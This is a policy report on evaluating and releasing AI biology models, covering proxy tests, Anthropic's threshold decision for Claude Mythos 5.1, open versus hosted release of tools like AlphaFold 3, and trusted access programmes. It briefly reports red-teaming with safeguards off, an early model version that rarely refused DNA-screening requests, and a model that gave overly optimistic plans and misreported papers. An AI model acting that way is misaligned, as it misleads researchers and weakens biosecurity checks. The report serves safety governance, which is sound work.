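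Bloomfield and colleagues proposed using proxies, which are tasks that need similar skills but produce nothing dangerous. One good example is a test that Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics, the gene therapy company that also provides the RNA test. It uses adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and often carries DNA into patients' cells in gene therapy. The model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell and estimates how likely each one is to assemble properly. Dyno compares the estimates with its laboratory results.

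The baseline for this test is ESM-2, the open protein model. Claude Mythos 5.1 beat a simple use of ESM-2 by reasoning alone, without a protein model or any training data for the task. No people have taken the test, so its results cannot show whether the model is as good as an expert. The task doesn't require conversation, so a university group could give its own protein model the same test if Dyno were willing to mark the answers.

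OpenAI now uses proxies for some of its models too. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for the latest version of its life-sciences model. Four cover knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting. The other four are closer to what a specialised model does, and include packaging gene-therapy viruses and how bacterial viruses evolve alongside small rings of DNA in their hosts. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another proxy, which Sequitur Research ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design ways to check its first results.

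A proxy is useful only if skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one. Anthropic describes its tests with Dyno as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Scientists have studied gene-therapy viruses intensively because they are medically useful, and a model may do much worse on a pathogen with less published data.

Excluding hazardous data from training makes proxy tests harder to interpret. A filtered model like Evo 2 could do well on a harmless proxy that uses viruses that infect bacteria but badly on human viruses, so the proxy would overstate its danger. A poor score would not show that an open-weight model is safe, since further training can cheaply undo the filtering. Anyone testing a model for open release should repeat the tests after such training.

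There are still very few tests of this kind, and most of the public ones come from companies testing general-purpose or tuned models. Good proxies need unpublished laboratory results, because a model may have seen published ones during training. Such results are scarce. Turner describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It contains just 21 results from seven academics. Funders who want safer biological models could help a lot by paying laboratories to produce harmless data and keep it private for testing.

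### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

After testing a model, a developer still has to make a decision based on the scores. OpenAI sorts many of its tests by threshold, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. Even then, much room for interpretation remains, as in Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

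The automated results were enough to justify caution about CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology questions, and 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic decided that the model might have crossed the threshold and kept the protections it had used for earlier models.

The evidence on CB-2, which concerns replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons, was mixed. On Dyno's RNA test, the model's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. But the biology red-teamers gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and no expert gave it a 4. A score of 2 meant that it saved experts time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

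The red-teamers found that the model produced few new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It produced optimistic plans and understated obstacles until challenged. It almost never invented a citation but sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. It also produced plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2.

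Another exercise fits this conclusion less well. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

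Frontier Design Group thought that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. Since the CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts, this is some evidence that the model was approaching that threshold. The evidence is not strong, because there were only five teams, all of them used the model, and the specialists were not among the few world-leading experts the threshold describes. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are not always good judges of that.

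An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the decision relied on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Some expert judgement is unavoidable because no automatic marking can reliably recognise an original idea in biology. But Anthropic could recruit more experts and publish how much they disagree.

Anthropic gave the experts an earlier version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals would not interfere with the testing. It later suspected that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the finished model, and poor judgement was one of the main reasons for the classification. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and that the problem only modestly reduces its confidence. It could have tested this directly with a few red-team sessions on the finished model with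 the outer filters switched off.

The outside reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power on the RNA test. Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens, which cost about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that a scientist in this field earns $150 to $250 an hour, which makes that time worth $300 to $750. Anthropic also ran a version with two million tokens, up to 24 hours of tool use and eight earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which supports the suspicion that the ordinary test understated its ability. More computing power would probably not have changed this decision, though, because the model had already done very well on the RNA test and Anthropic based its conclusion on the weaknesses that people found.

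The lack of an independent assessment is more serious. Outside experts took part in the red-teaming and Dyno marked the sequence tests, but only Anthropic published a judgement on the biological risk. For the risk of AI automating its own research, by contrast, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 and published METR's conclusions in the system card. An equivalent biology assessment would have let readers compare two judgements of much the same evidence.

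Outside testing can also improve a model before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It found no distinct step change in biological ability, but one early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in the DNA screening test. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all, and released the model on 17 November.

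The CB-2 decision affected access to Mythos 5.1 less than might be expected, because Anthropic kept the wider biology restrictions it had introduced with Mythos 5 and would relax them only for vetted life-science users. If the classification was wrong, these restrictions would have limited some of the damage.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results for two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that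 the model had not reached CB-2.

The larger exercise partly answers the complaint about small numbers. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden advance in time. Anthropic already sets thresholds in advance for its automated tests, such as 0.80 on the virology tasks. It could do the same for the human exercises, for example with a feasibility score that would trigger stronger restrictions. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least see when a model had exceeded it.

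## Choosing between open, hosted and withheld release

After testing a model, a developer has to decide how much of it to release. Carter and Butchello treat the code, the training data and the weights as separate choices. The code alone shows how a model works, which may be enough for a journal to judge the method. Anyone with both the code and the data can train an equivalent model, so publishing both restricts access only if training is very expensive. The weights are the finished model. A developer can also keep all three private and either let outsiders send requests to the model or give them no access.

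| Form of release | Example | What the developer can still do | What a researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights for everyone | Evo 2 | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore | Nothing, given suitable computers and skills |
| Weights on request, under a licence | AlphaFold 3 since November 2024 | See who has a copy, refuse new requests, enforce the licence in court | Anonymity, and any use the licence forbids |
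| Public server with limited functions | AlphaFold Server | See and block requests, fix faults, close the server | Large studies, unsupported molecules, a view of the model's workings |
| Interface for approved users | GPT-Rosalind | All of that, and shut out a particular person or organisation | Time spent applying, and all access if the developer refuses |
| Internal use only | IsoDDE, a drug-discovery system from Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off | Everything | The model itself |

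Under a licence, the developer knows who received a copy of the weights but cannot see what they do with it. According to Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights, each file contains a unique identifier and Google may keep records of who downloaded it. If a copy turned up online, Google could probably trace it to the person who requested it. This may deter people from passing the weights on, but it wouldn't undo a leak.

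Internal use can still benefit outsiders. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics might unfold in the country. Government agencies ask about particular scenarios, and the laboratory's staff run the model and explain the results in briefings, without handing over the model itself. But each run needs so much computing that the laboratory can answer only a limited number of questions, and few journals will publish results from a model that readers cannot obtain.

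### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have changed how they release AlphaFold 3, which they described in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold 2 did, and also how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. At first, the companies offered a free server for non-commercial research but withheld the code and weights.

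Scientists soon ran into the server's limits. The server accepted 10 requests a day at first and later 20, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. At 20 a day, a study of 10,000 protein pairs would take 500 days. Users also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a new drug candidate.

By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. Much of their anger was at the journal, which expects academics to share the code behind their papers. They complained that peer reviewers had repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. One reviewer, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and did not get to review the revised paper. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal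 considers several factors, including biosecurity, and can work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, a plain outline of an algorithm.

The companies then said they were working on releasing the model for academic use within six months. They released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper, according to an update to Google's launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request. The request form is now also open to other non-commercial bodies, including government bodies and journalists. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, use them commercially or train a similar model on the model's output.

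Other groups had already started building their own versions. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University worked from the pseudocode in the *Nature* paper. In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open model that can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. By February 2026, models patterned on AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching it, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

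On 27 May 2026, the nonprofit research organisation Biohub (2026) announced ESMFold2, the structure predictor that Claude later used in Anthropic's protein design experiment. Biohub's public code page, *A world model of protein biology*, says that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of datasets. Biohub released it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Google's restrictions therefore kept drug companies from having an equally good model of their own for at most about two years.

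### What the delay achieved

Google considered safety before the launch, consulting more than 50 specialists in biosecurity, research and industry. On launch day, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the model "can be safely released". That judgement accompanied a hosted release, so it doesn't prove that the company thought open weights were equally safe. But soon after the protest began, the company agreed to share the weights, and in its November update it gave helping research as the purpose and mentioned no new safety findings. If fear of misuse had been the main reason for the delay, the company would probably have explained what had changed.

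Google DeepMind was fairly candid about its commercial motive. According to *Nature*'s news report, quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company initially defended the AlphaFold3 server as a balance between research access and its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

The rules also help to separate safety motives from commercial ones. A safety rule should depend on how dangerous a request or user is, as the server's block on certain viral proteins does. The ban on commercial use fails this test, because it excludes a drug company with excellent security but lets an academic at a little-known institute apply. The ban on training similar models mainly protects Google from competitors. The fixed list of small molecules is harder to classify, since it excluded new drug candidates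 but could also have excluded toxins.

The six-month delay gave Isomorphic a head start and slowed academics, who spent some of that time rebuilding a model that already existed. It also meant that every outside user had to go through a server with safeguards. This was a real safety benefit but probably a small one, because the developers themselves thought the biosecurity risk was marginal. There seems to be no public evidence that the delay prevented any misuse.

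Isomorphic was more secretive about IsoDDE, which it announced on 10 February 2026. Its 27-page technical report describes what the system can do but gives little detail on how it works, and the company has no plans to reveal more. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, expects others to match and then overtake IsoDDE because there is still a lot to gain from existing data.

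Withholding AlphaFold 3's weights delayed others only briefly, because the paper explained the method well enough for them to begin copying it. Isomorphic's motive for withholding them was clearly commercial, but the case is also relevant to releasing dangerous models. A developer who wants to keep a hazardous capability scarce has to consider what the paper reveals as carefully as whether to release the weights, especially now that coding agents can rebuild some tools from their published descriptions.

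### AlphaProteo and ESM3

Google DeepMind was more cautious with AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Its announcement, *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (5 September 2024), offered neither a server nor a download. The announcement reported that AlphaProteo's designs bound seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than designs from the best existing methods. AlphaProteo failed on an eighth target, which the team had chosen for its difficulty.

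Instead, three selected outside research groups, all at the Francis Crick Institute in London, tested some of AlphaProteo's strongest designs and confirmed that they bound much as the model had predicted. Some of the designs stopped the virus that causes COVID-19 from infecting cells. These tests are good independent evidence that those proteins work, but much weaker evidence about the model, because a scientist who receives a few successful designs cannot find out how often the model fails or what it would produce for a different target.

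Google DeepMind said that outside experts were informing its "phased approach" to sharing AlphaProteo. Safety is a more plausible reason for caution than with AlphaFold 3, since AlphaProteo creates proteins instead of predicting their shapes. But Isomorphic was also exploring the model for drug design, so the reason could also be commercial. The announcement did not say who would get access next or what would have to happen first, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is a phased release or a decision to keep the model private.

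Keeping AlphaProteo private delayed public access to this capability only temporarily. In May 2026, 20 months after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProteo, Biohub released a binder-design system along with ESMFold2 for anyone to download. Its success rate for small binders ranged from 36% to 88% across five targets. These results show that it is a strong tool for the same job, but not whether it is better than AlphaProteo, because most of its targets differed from AlphaProteo's.

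EvolutionaryScale chose a compromise for ESM3 in June 2024. It published only the smallest version, trained on filtered data, and kept the largest on its own computers. Scientists could examine the small model's internals and adapt it, while the company kept control of the large one. That control mattered because larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems. This approach is much less useful when the small version can already do the dangerous task.

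The split also suited EvolutionaryScale's business. At launch, the hosted service was a closed trial, and the company gave priority to applicants whose work might most advance science. Ranking applicants this way is sensible when computing is scarce, but it doesn't check whether they pose a security risk. The company opened the service to a wider public trial in January 2025, according to an update to its launch announcement. It later replaced the small model's non-commercial licence with the MIT licence.

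EvolutionaryScale joined Biohub in 2025. Before releasing the weights of ESMFold2 and a related six-billion-parameter protein language model, Biohub tested how much the models would help with particular tasks relevant to misuse and considered what comparable open models could already do. Comparing a model with existing open ones is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on this reasoning, a series of small increases could make a large capability public without anyone having approved the total increase.

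Biohub's hosted platform is stricter than its downloads because it blocks keywords and sequences associated with controlled pathogens and toxins. Scientists with a legitimate need can ask for an exemption, but Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says a review may take up to 30 days. The filter does not cover copies that people run on their own machines, so it mostly affects those without the hardware or skill to do that. It may still stop some casual misuse, but the people most likely to wait for an exemption are honest scientists at poorly equipped laboratories, whom a free platform is supposed to help.

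### Leaving materials with a custodian

A developer who doesn't want to judge every access request can ask another organisation to do it. Microsoft tried this in 2025, making the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, the custodian of data and software from a study of how well DNA suppliers' screening handles AI-designed sequences. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) sets out the terms.

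A scientist who wants the materials applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The materials are divided into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that is tailored to the materials they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose them.

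Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify materials once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer operate. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and administration in perpetuity. *Science* accepted these terms when it published the study in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

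An independent custodian has less reason than a company to refuse a competitor or a critic. If Google had left the AlphaFold 3 weights with an independent body in May 2024, a committee could have decided on safety grounds which academics got access, while a separate licence protected Isomorphic's business. It would then have been clear which restrictions were for safety and which were commercial. The provision for declassification is just as valuable, because restrictions otherwise tend to last until somebody protests.

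But a custodian that hands over files must, like any licensor, trust the recipient to keep the agreement. To prevent copying, it would have to host the materials on its own computers, which is manageable for datasets and small programs but expensive for a large model with thousands of users. Even the simpler version takes a lot of work. A small organisation with similar materials told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time verifying every user and might need lawyers for data agreements and export rules.

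### The case for openness

Scientists want open models partly so they can check each other's claims. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, called the AlphaFold 3 paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper". Scientists can compare a hosted model's predictions with newly measured structures, but they cannot retrain the model or verify how its makers tested it. Defenders of managed access reply that a host can give reviewers everything in confidence. That would answer much of the objection, but *Nature*'s reviewers asked for AlphaFold 3's code and didn't get it. A journal that accepts a restricted release should make reviewers' access a condition of publication.

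Researchers also need a fixed version of the model to refer to in published papers, and a host can change its model at any time. Biohub includes dates in the names of some hosted models, which lets researchers identify the version they used, but the host still has to keep that version running.

Openness also brings scrutiny from people the developer didn't choose. After AlphaFold 2 came out, AlQuraishi and others built OpenFold, an open copy they could retrain. They found that it could predict the rough shape of beta sheets even when its training examples contained only alpha helices. This finding is useful for safety because developers who leave hazardous data out of training hope the model won't work out what is missing. For a dangerous model, letting outside experts study the weights on secure computers is probably the right substitute for open release, though fewer experts will take part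 and the company will usually have picked them.

Hosted release, like open release, can help poorer institutions. A free download is little use to a laboratory that lacks graphics cards or anybody who can install the software. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted service with a simple interface can reach more people, because it supplies the computing and requires less expertise. AlphaFold Server gave many biologists this kind of access, at least for small jobs.

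However, a host can change its prices and quotas or close the service. EvolutionaryScale offered its public trial free for only a limited time, so it would be risky to plan a three-year project around it. Users may also distrust the host. Some people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they feared that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A good hosted service can be fairer than a download, but only if it has stable funding and an operator that its users trust.

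Private data is a stronger reason for openness. A hospital may be unable to send patients' genetic data to an outside company, and a drug company will hesitate to reveal the molecules it is working on. Either can run the model on its own computers if it has the weights. AlQuraishi also wanted a reproducible AlphaFold 3 so that people could train new versions on private collections of data. Some hosts let users adapt a model with their own data, but users still have to send that data to the host.

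A licence that lets approved organisations install the weights on their own computers, as AlphaFold 3's does for non-commercial users, would solve the privacy problem, but the developer could no longer monitor how they use the model. A compromise is to install the model on secure computers that the user's institution controls but that prevent anyone from exporting the weights. This would be excessive for most biological tools, which are low-risk. For a few high-risk models, it might satisfy both the developer and the owner of the data, provided someone funded it.

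### Money and credit for academic developers

A company can host a model as part of its business, but a university laboratory usually depends on temporary grants and students who will leave. The laboratory would have to pay for computers, write an interface, check applicants, fix the software and answer users' questions for as long as people used the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* says that promotion committees give little credit for this work. It argues that managed access is therefore unlikely to catch on in academic laboratories, where it says most new development happens.

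Carter and Butchello's interviews support this worry. A small foundation that shares biological datasets had spent a lot of time and legal fees on licences because contributors wanted different terms. It also had to pay hosting fees and worried about legal liability. The US national laboratories, by contrast, already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff they needed. Many journals and funders also require scientists to share their data and tools openly, so a cautious group may have fewer places to publish. Requiring every laboratory to host its own risky models would favour large institutions and tempt smaller ones to publish the weights or avoid the topic.

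Controlling access to a lower-risk model can take little work. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model, as EvolutionaryScale did for the open version of ESM3. Standard licences would save each group from hiring a lawyer, and several interviewees asked for them. Neither measure is enough for the highest-risk models, which need people to check applicants and computers to run the model.

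Shared platforms are the best answer to the cost of hosting. Funders could host the models they pay for, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals should create or support platforms for the tools they publish. A shared platform could also give developers benefits such as user numbers, which they could show to a promotion committee.

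Microsoft's agreement with *Science* may be the most useful precedent for academics, though few of them could afford to endow a custodian. Microsoft's scientists kept hazardous materials behind a review process and still published in a journal that promotion committees already value. If more journals accepted restricted materials on condition that reviewers could examine them, young scientists could withhold hazardous materials from open release without giving up the publications their careers depend on. Journals and funders would still have to find the money for hosting.

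## Vetting users and running trusted access programmes

A developer that hosts a hazardous model only for approved users needs a way to choose them. Companies usually do this through a trusted access programme, which vets applicants and gives the successful ones a more capable or less restricted model. Vetting can fail by admitting a malicious user, who will then meet fewer refusals than a member of the public would, or by rejecting an honest scientist, who then has to use a weaker or more heavily filtered model.

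The developer has to find out whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they belong to a real institution, and what they want the model for. If the customer is an organisation, the developer also needs to know whether that organisation can control its staff and accounts, because one approval may cover hundreds of people the developer never meets.

### Checking a person and a project

Carter and Butchello adapted many of their suggested checks from DNA suppliers, which already screen their customers. The checks are cumulative, so a user who needs the strictest approval goes through all three stages in the table.

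| What the developer wants to establish | Suggested checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The user is identifiable and legitimate | An automated check of an email address or phone number, and evidence of affiliation, such as an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group | Full model at level 2, hosted access at level 3 |
| The user also has a reason to use the tool | A phone or video call, or government identification, plus evidence of a place in the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission | Full model at level 3, hosted access at level 4 |
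| The user also has a specific project that requires the tool | Funding documents, evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans | Full model at level 4 |

The first stage mostly lets the developer trace the user later. That may deter casual misuse, and a few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that basic checks, combined with hosted access, could also make bots and AI agents less likely to use a tool. But a developer can learn almost nothing about a person's intentions from an institutional email address.

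The vaccine laboratory's level 4 model illustrates the later stages. An outside virologist who wanted hosted access might have a video call with the laboratory, point to some publications and explain why the model would be useful. Before handing over the weights, the laboratory could also ask for the grant documents and call one of the virologist's colleagues. The call to the colleague is probably the most informative check, because the answer comes from someone other than the applicant.

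DNA suppliers are often stricter than this. When a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin, many suppliers ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate, and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello suggest lighter checks for AI tools because the tools provide only information, and the user still has to obtain physical materials. This is reasonable for a single design, but a user with approved access to a model may send it thousands of requests, whereas a DNA supplier can review each order separately. The initial approval therefore deserves more care than it would if it covered only one design.

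The framework covers an institution's internal controls in less detail. It calls for evidence of institutional oversight only at the final stage, and mainly covers individual scientists requesting a tool. The large AI companies sell mostly to organisations, so their programmes put much more emphasis on how customers supervise their own people.

### OpenAI's programmes for its mainline models

OpenAI has several access programmes for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The document refers to the safety report for ChatGPT agent, so it was written in or after July 2025, when that system was released.

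OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work, and its trusted access programme is meant to reduce it. An institution asks its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the intended use and the institution's governance, including its biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks weapons-related answers and monitors for abuse.

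OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a more formal programme with a public application form. It covers the company's mainline models, not GPT-Rosalind. Organisations can apply without an existing account, which makes the programme easier to enter than one that starts with an account representative. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and connection to the organisation, and the authority to act for it. The research must also fit the organisation's mission, so a software company would need to explain a new interest in virology. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, including after approval.

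As of June 2026, the terms that applicants accept allow a wide range of work. Approved uses can include developing vaccines and drugs, analysing genomes, public health, quality control, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which probably means assessing companies for investors. But each customer may do only the work described in its own approved application. Customers must report any material change to the information on their form, so a laboratory approved for cancer genomics would have to tell OpenAI if it wanted to start designing vaccines.

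Applicants also make declarations about their internal controls:

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as anonymous reporting
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who handles insider threats and oversees use of the programme

Applicants tick the statements on the form that apply to them, so it is not entirely clear whether OpenAI would refuse an organisation that could not tick them all.

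A customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise or breach of the terms. Including suspected incidents is sensible, since an organisation might otherwise investigate for weeks before telling anyone. But the wording is awkward because, read literally, the 24 hours begin with the incident, which the customer may not notice until later.

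OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand further assurances before letting the customer continue. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. These powers are useful to a developer that may suddenly learn of a new danger, but they make a hosted model even harder for scientists to rely on.

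The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs if somebody uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. A large drug company can have its lawyers assess the risk, but a small institute might be unable to accept an open-ended liability, however careful its scientists are.

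### The gradual opening of GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind has its own programme, which OpenAI opened on 16 April 2026 to qualified customers in the United States with accounts on Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the nonprofit Allen Institute.

OpenAI judges applicants on three principles. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have governance, compliance and controls against misuse. It must also restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed computing environment, so approving a company does not automatically approve everyone who works there.

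OpenAI extended access to GPT‑Rosalind to organisations in other countries while the model was still a research preview. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced this together with an updated version of the model, and named the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as one of the organisations OpenAI would support. OpenAI also began to offer qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that it manages itself. This removed one obstacle for smaller institutions, which might have good scientists but no reason to buy software for a whole workforce. The announcement also mentions Rosalind Biodefense, through which OpenAI wants to reach people working on public health, preparedness and defence against biological threats.

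On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide, still through its trusted access programme, with published prices taking effect on 5 October.

This was a staged release in that each step admitted more kinds of customer. But OpenAI's announcements do not give any findings from the American phase that justified the wider one, such as how many applications it had refused or whether anyone had misused the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the checks between steps could have stopped access to GPT-Rosalind from growing. With GPT-2, the company published what it had learned between stages.

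OpenAI has also promised eligible organisations the latest Rosalind models as they come out. This saves customers from reapplying every few months, but an organisation approved for the April model could receive a much more capable one without a new review. A developer could prevent this by assessing how much each new version increases biological ability and vetting users again only when the increase is major.

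### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic started later and moved more cautiously. In late August 2026, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists it was setting up with the US government. Everyone else working in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models, because Claude Fable blocked professional biology and drug development requests.

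Anthropic gave more details in September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program could use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stayed in place. Approval for biology therefore did not unlock the model's computer security abilities, which have a separate programme. At that point, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. R&D World described the life sciences programme as invitation-only.

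Researchers can now apply to the programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to it for access to the November model, and describes those who already have access as vetted organisations. Press reports describe two kinds of approval. A standard grant covers a team and comes up for renewal every year, while a high-risk grant covers one project and comes up for renewal every six months. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 mentions neither grant, so these terms remain unconfirmed.

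Two such grants would be a sensible design, similar to Carter and Butchello's distinction between a user with a reason to use a tool and a user with a specific project. Shorter renewal periods also reduce how long an outdated approval stays in force. If a team's circumstances change at a random point in the year, the next review is an average of six months away with yearly renewal and three months away with six-monthly renewal. The extra paperwork would be hard to justify for ordinary drug research but easier to justify for a project involving a dangerous pathogen.

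How much a scientist gains from trusted access depends heavily on their field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A physicist would gain almost nothing from joining the programme, but a protein designer could gain much more, since nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to them in laboratory tests.

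Even in protein design, Anthropic's older line of models performs nearly as well as Mythos. On a test of designing protein binders within 24 hours, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. But Anthropic ran Opus without safeguards, so the result does not show how much help an unapproved biologist would get from it.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Eligible computer security customers who already have a no-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 while Anthropic prepares a system that stores the data on customers' own infrastructure. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, which could be a problem for a hospital that wants to analyse patients' data.

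### How the programmes compare

The programmes differ in what they give approved users. OpenAI's special access relaxes the safeguards on its services, and GPT-Rosalind is a separate model tuned for biology. Anthropic gives life scientists a version of its leading model with safeguards designed for their work.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | Scope and renewal | Main duties |
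|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | The intended use that OpenAI reviewed; no renewal period given | Follow the ordinary usage policies and accept monitoring |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose, including new customers | Use of OpenAI's mainline models for vetted biological work | Activities in the approved application; no fixed renewal, but OpenAI can ask for new evidence | Keep the application accurate, oversee access and report incidents within 24 hours |
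| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide since the preview; only US Enterprise customers at launch | OpenAI's specialised life sciences models, including new versions | Approved users within the organisation; no renewal period given | Maintain governance, controls against misuse and a secure environment |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers; at first, invited US organisations | Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for professional life science research | Team or single project, renewed yearly or every six months, according to press reports | Accept 30-day data retention by default |

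OpenAI has published much more about its customers' duties than Anthropic has, but that doesn't necessarily mean its vetting is stricter. A company can ask for many assurances without checking most of them, or investigate every applicant without publishing much about it. Anthropic's early participants may have received unusually close scrutiny because there were few of them and the government was involved.

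### Insiders, stolen accounts and false declarations

Vetting is least effective against a real scientist at a legitimate institution who intends harm. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The suspect had died before trial. If the department was right, the attacker would probably have passed every check in the NTI framework, including the one for a specific project.

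In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic first reported having participants in its life sciences programme at the end of that period, so these cases are unlikely to be failures of the programme's vetting. Work that could support a weapon is also not always intended for one. Still, the cases are a good reason not to treat scientific credentials as proof of harmless intentions.

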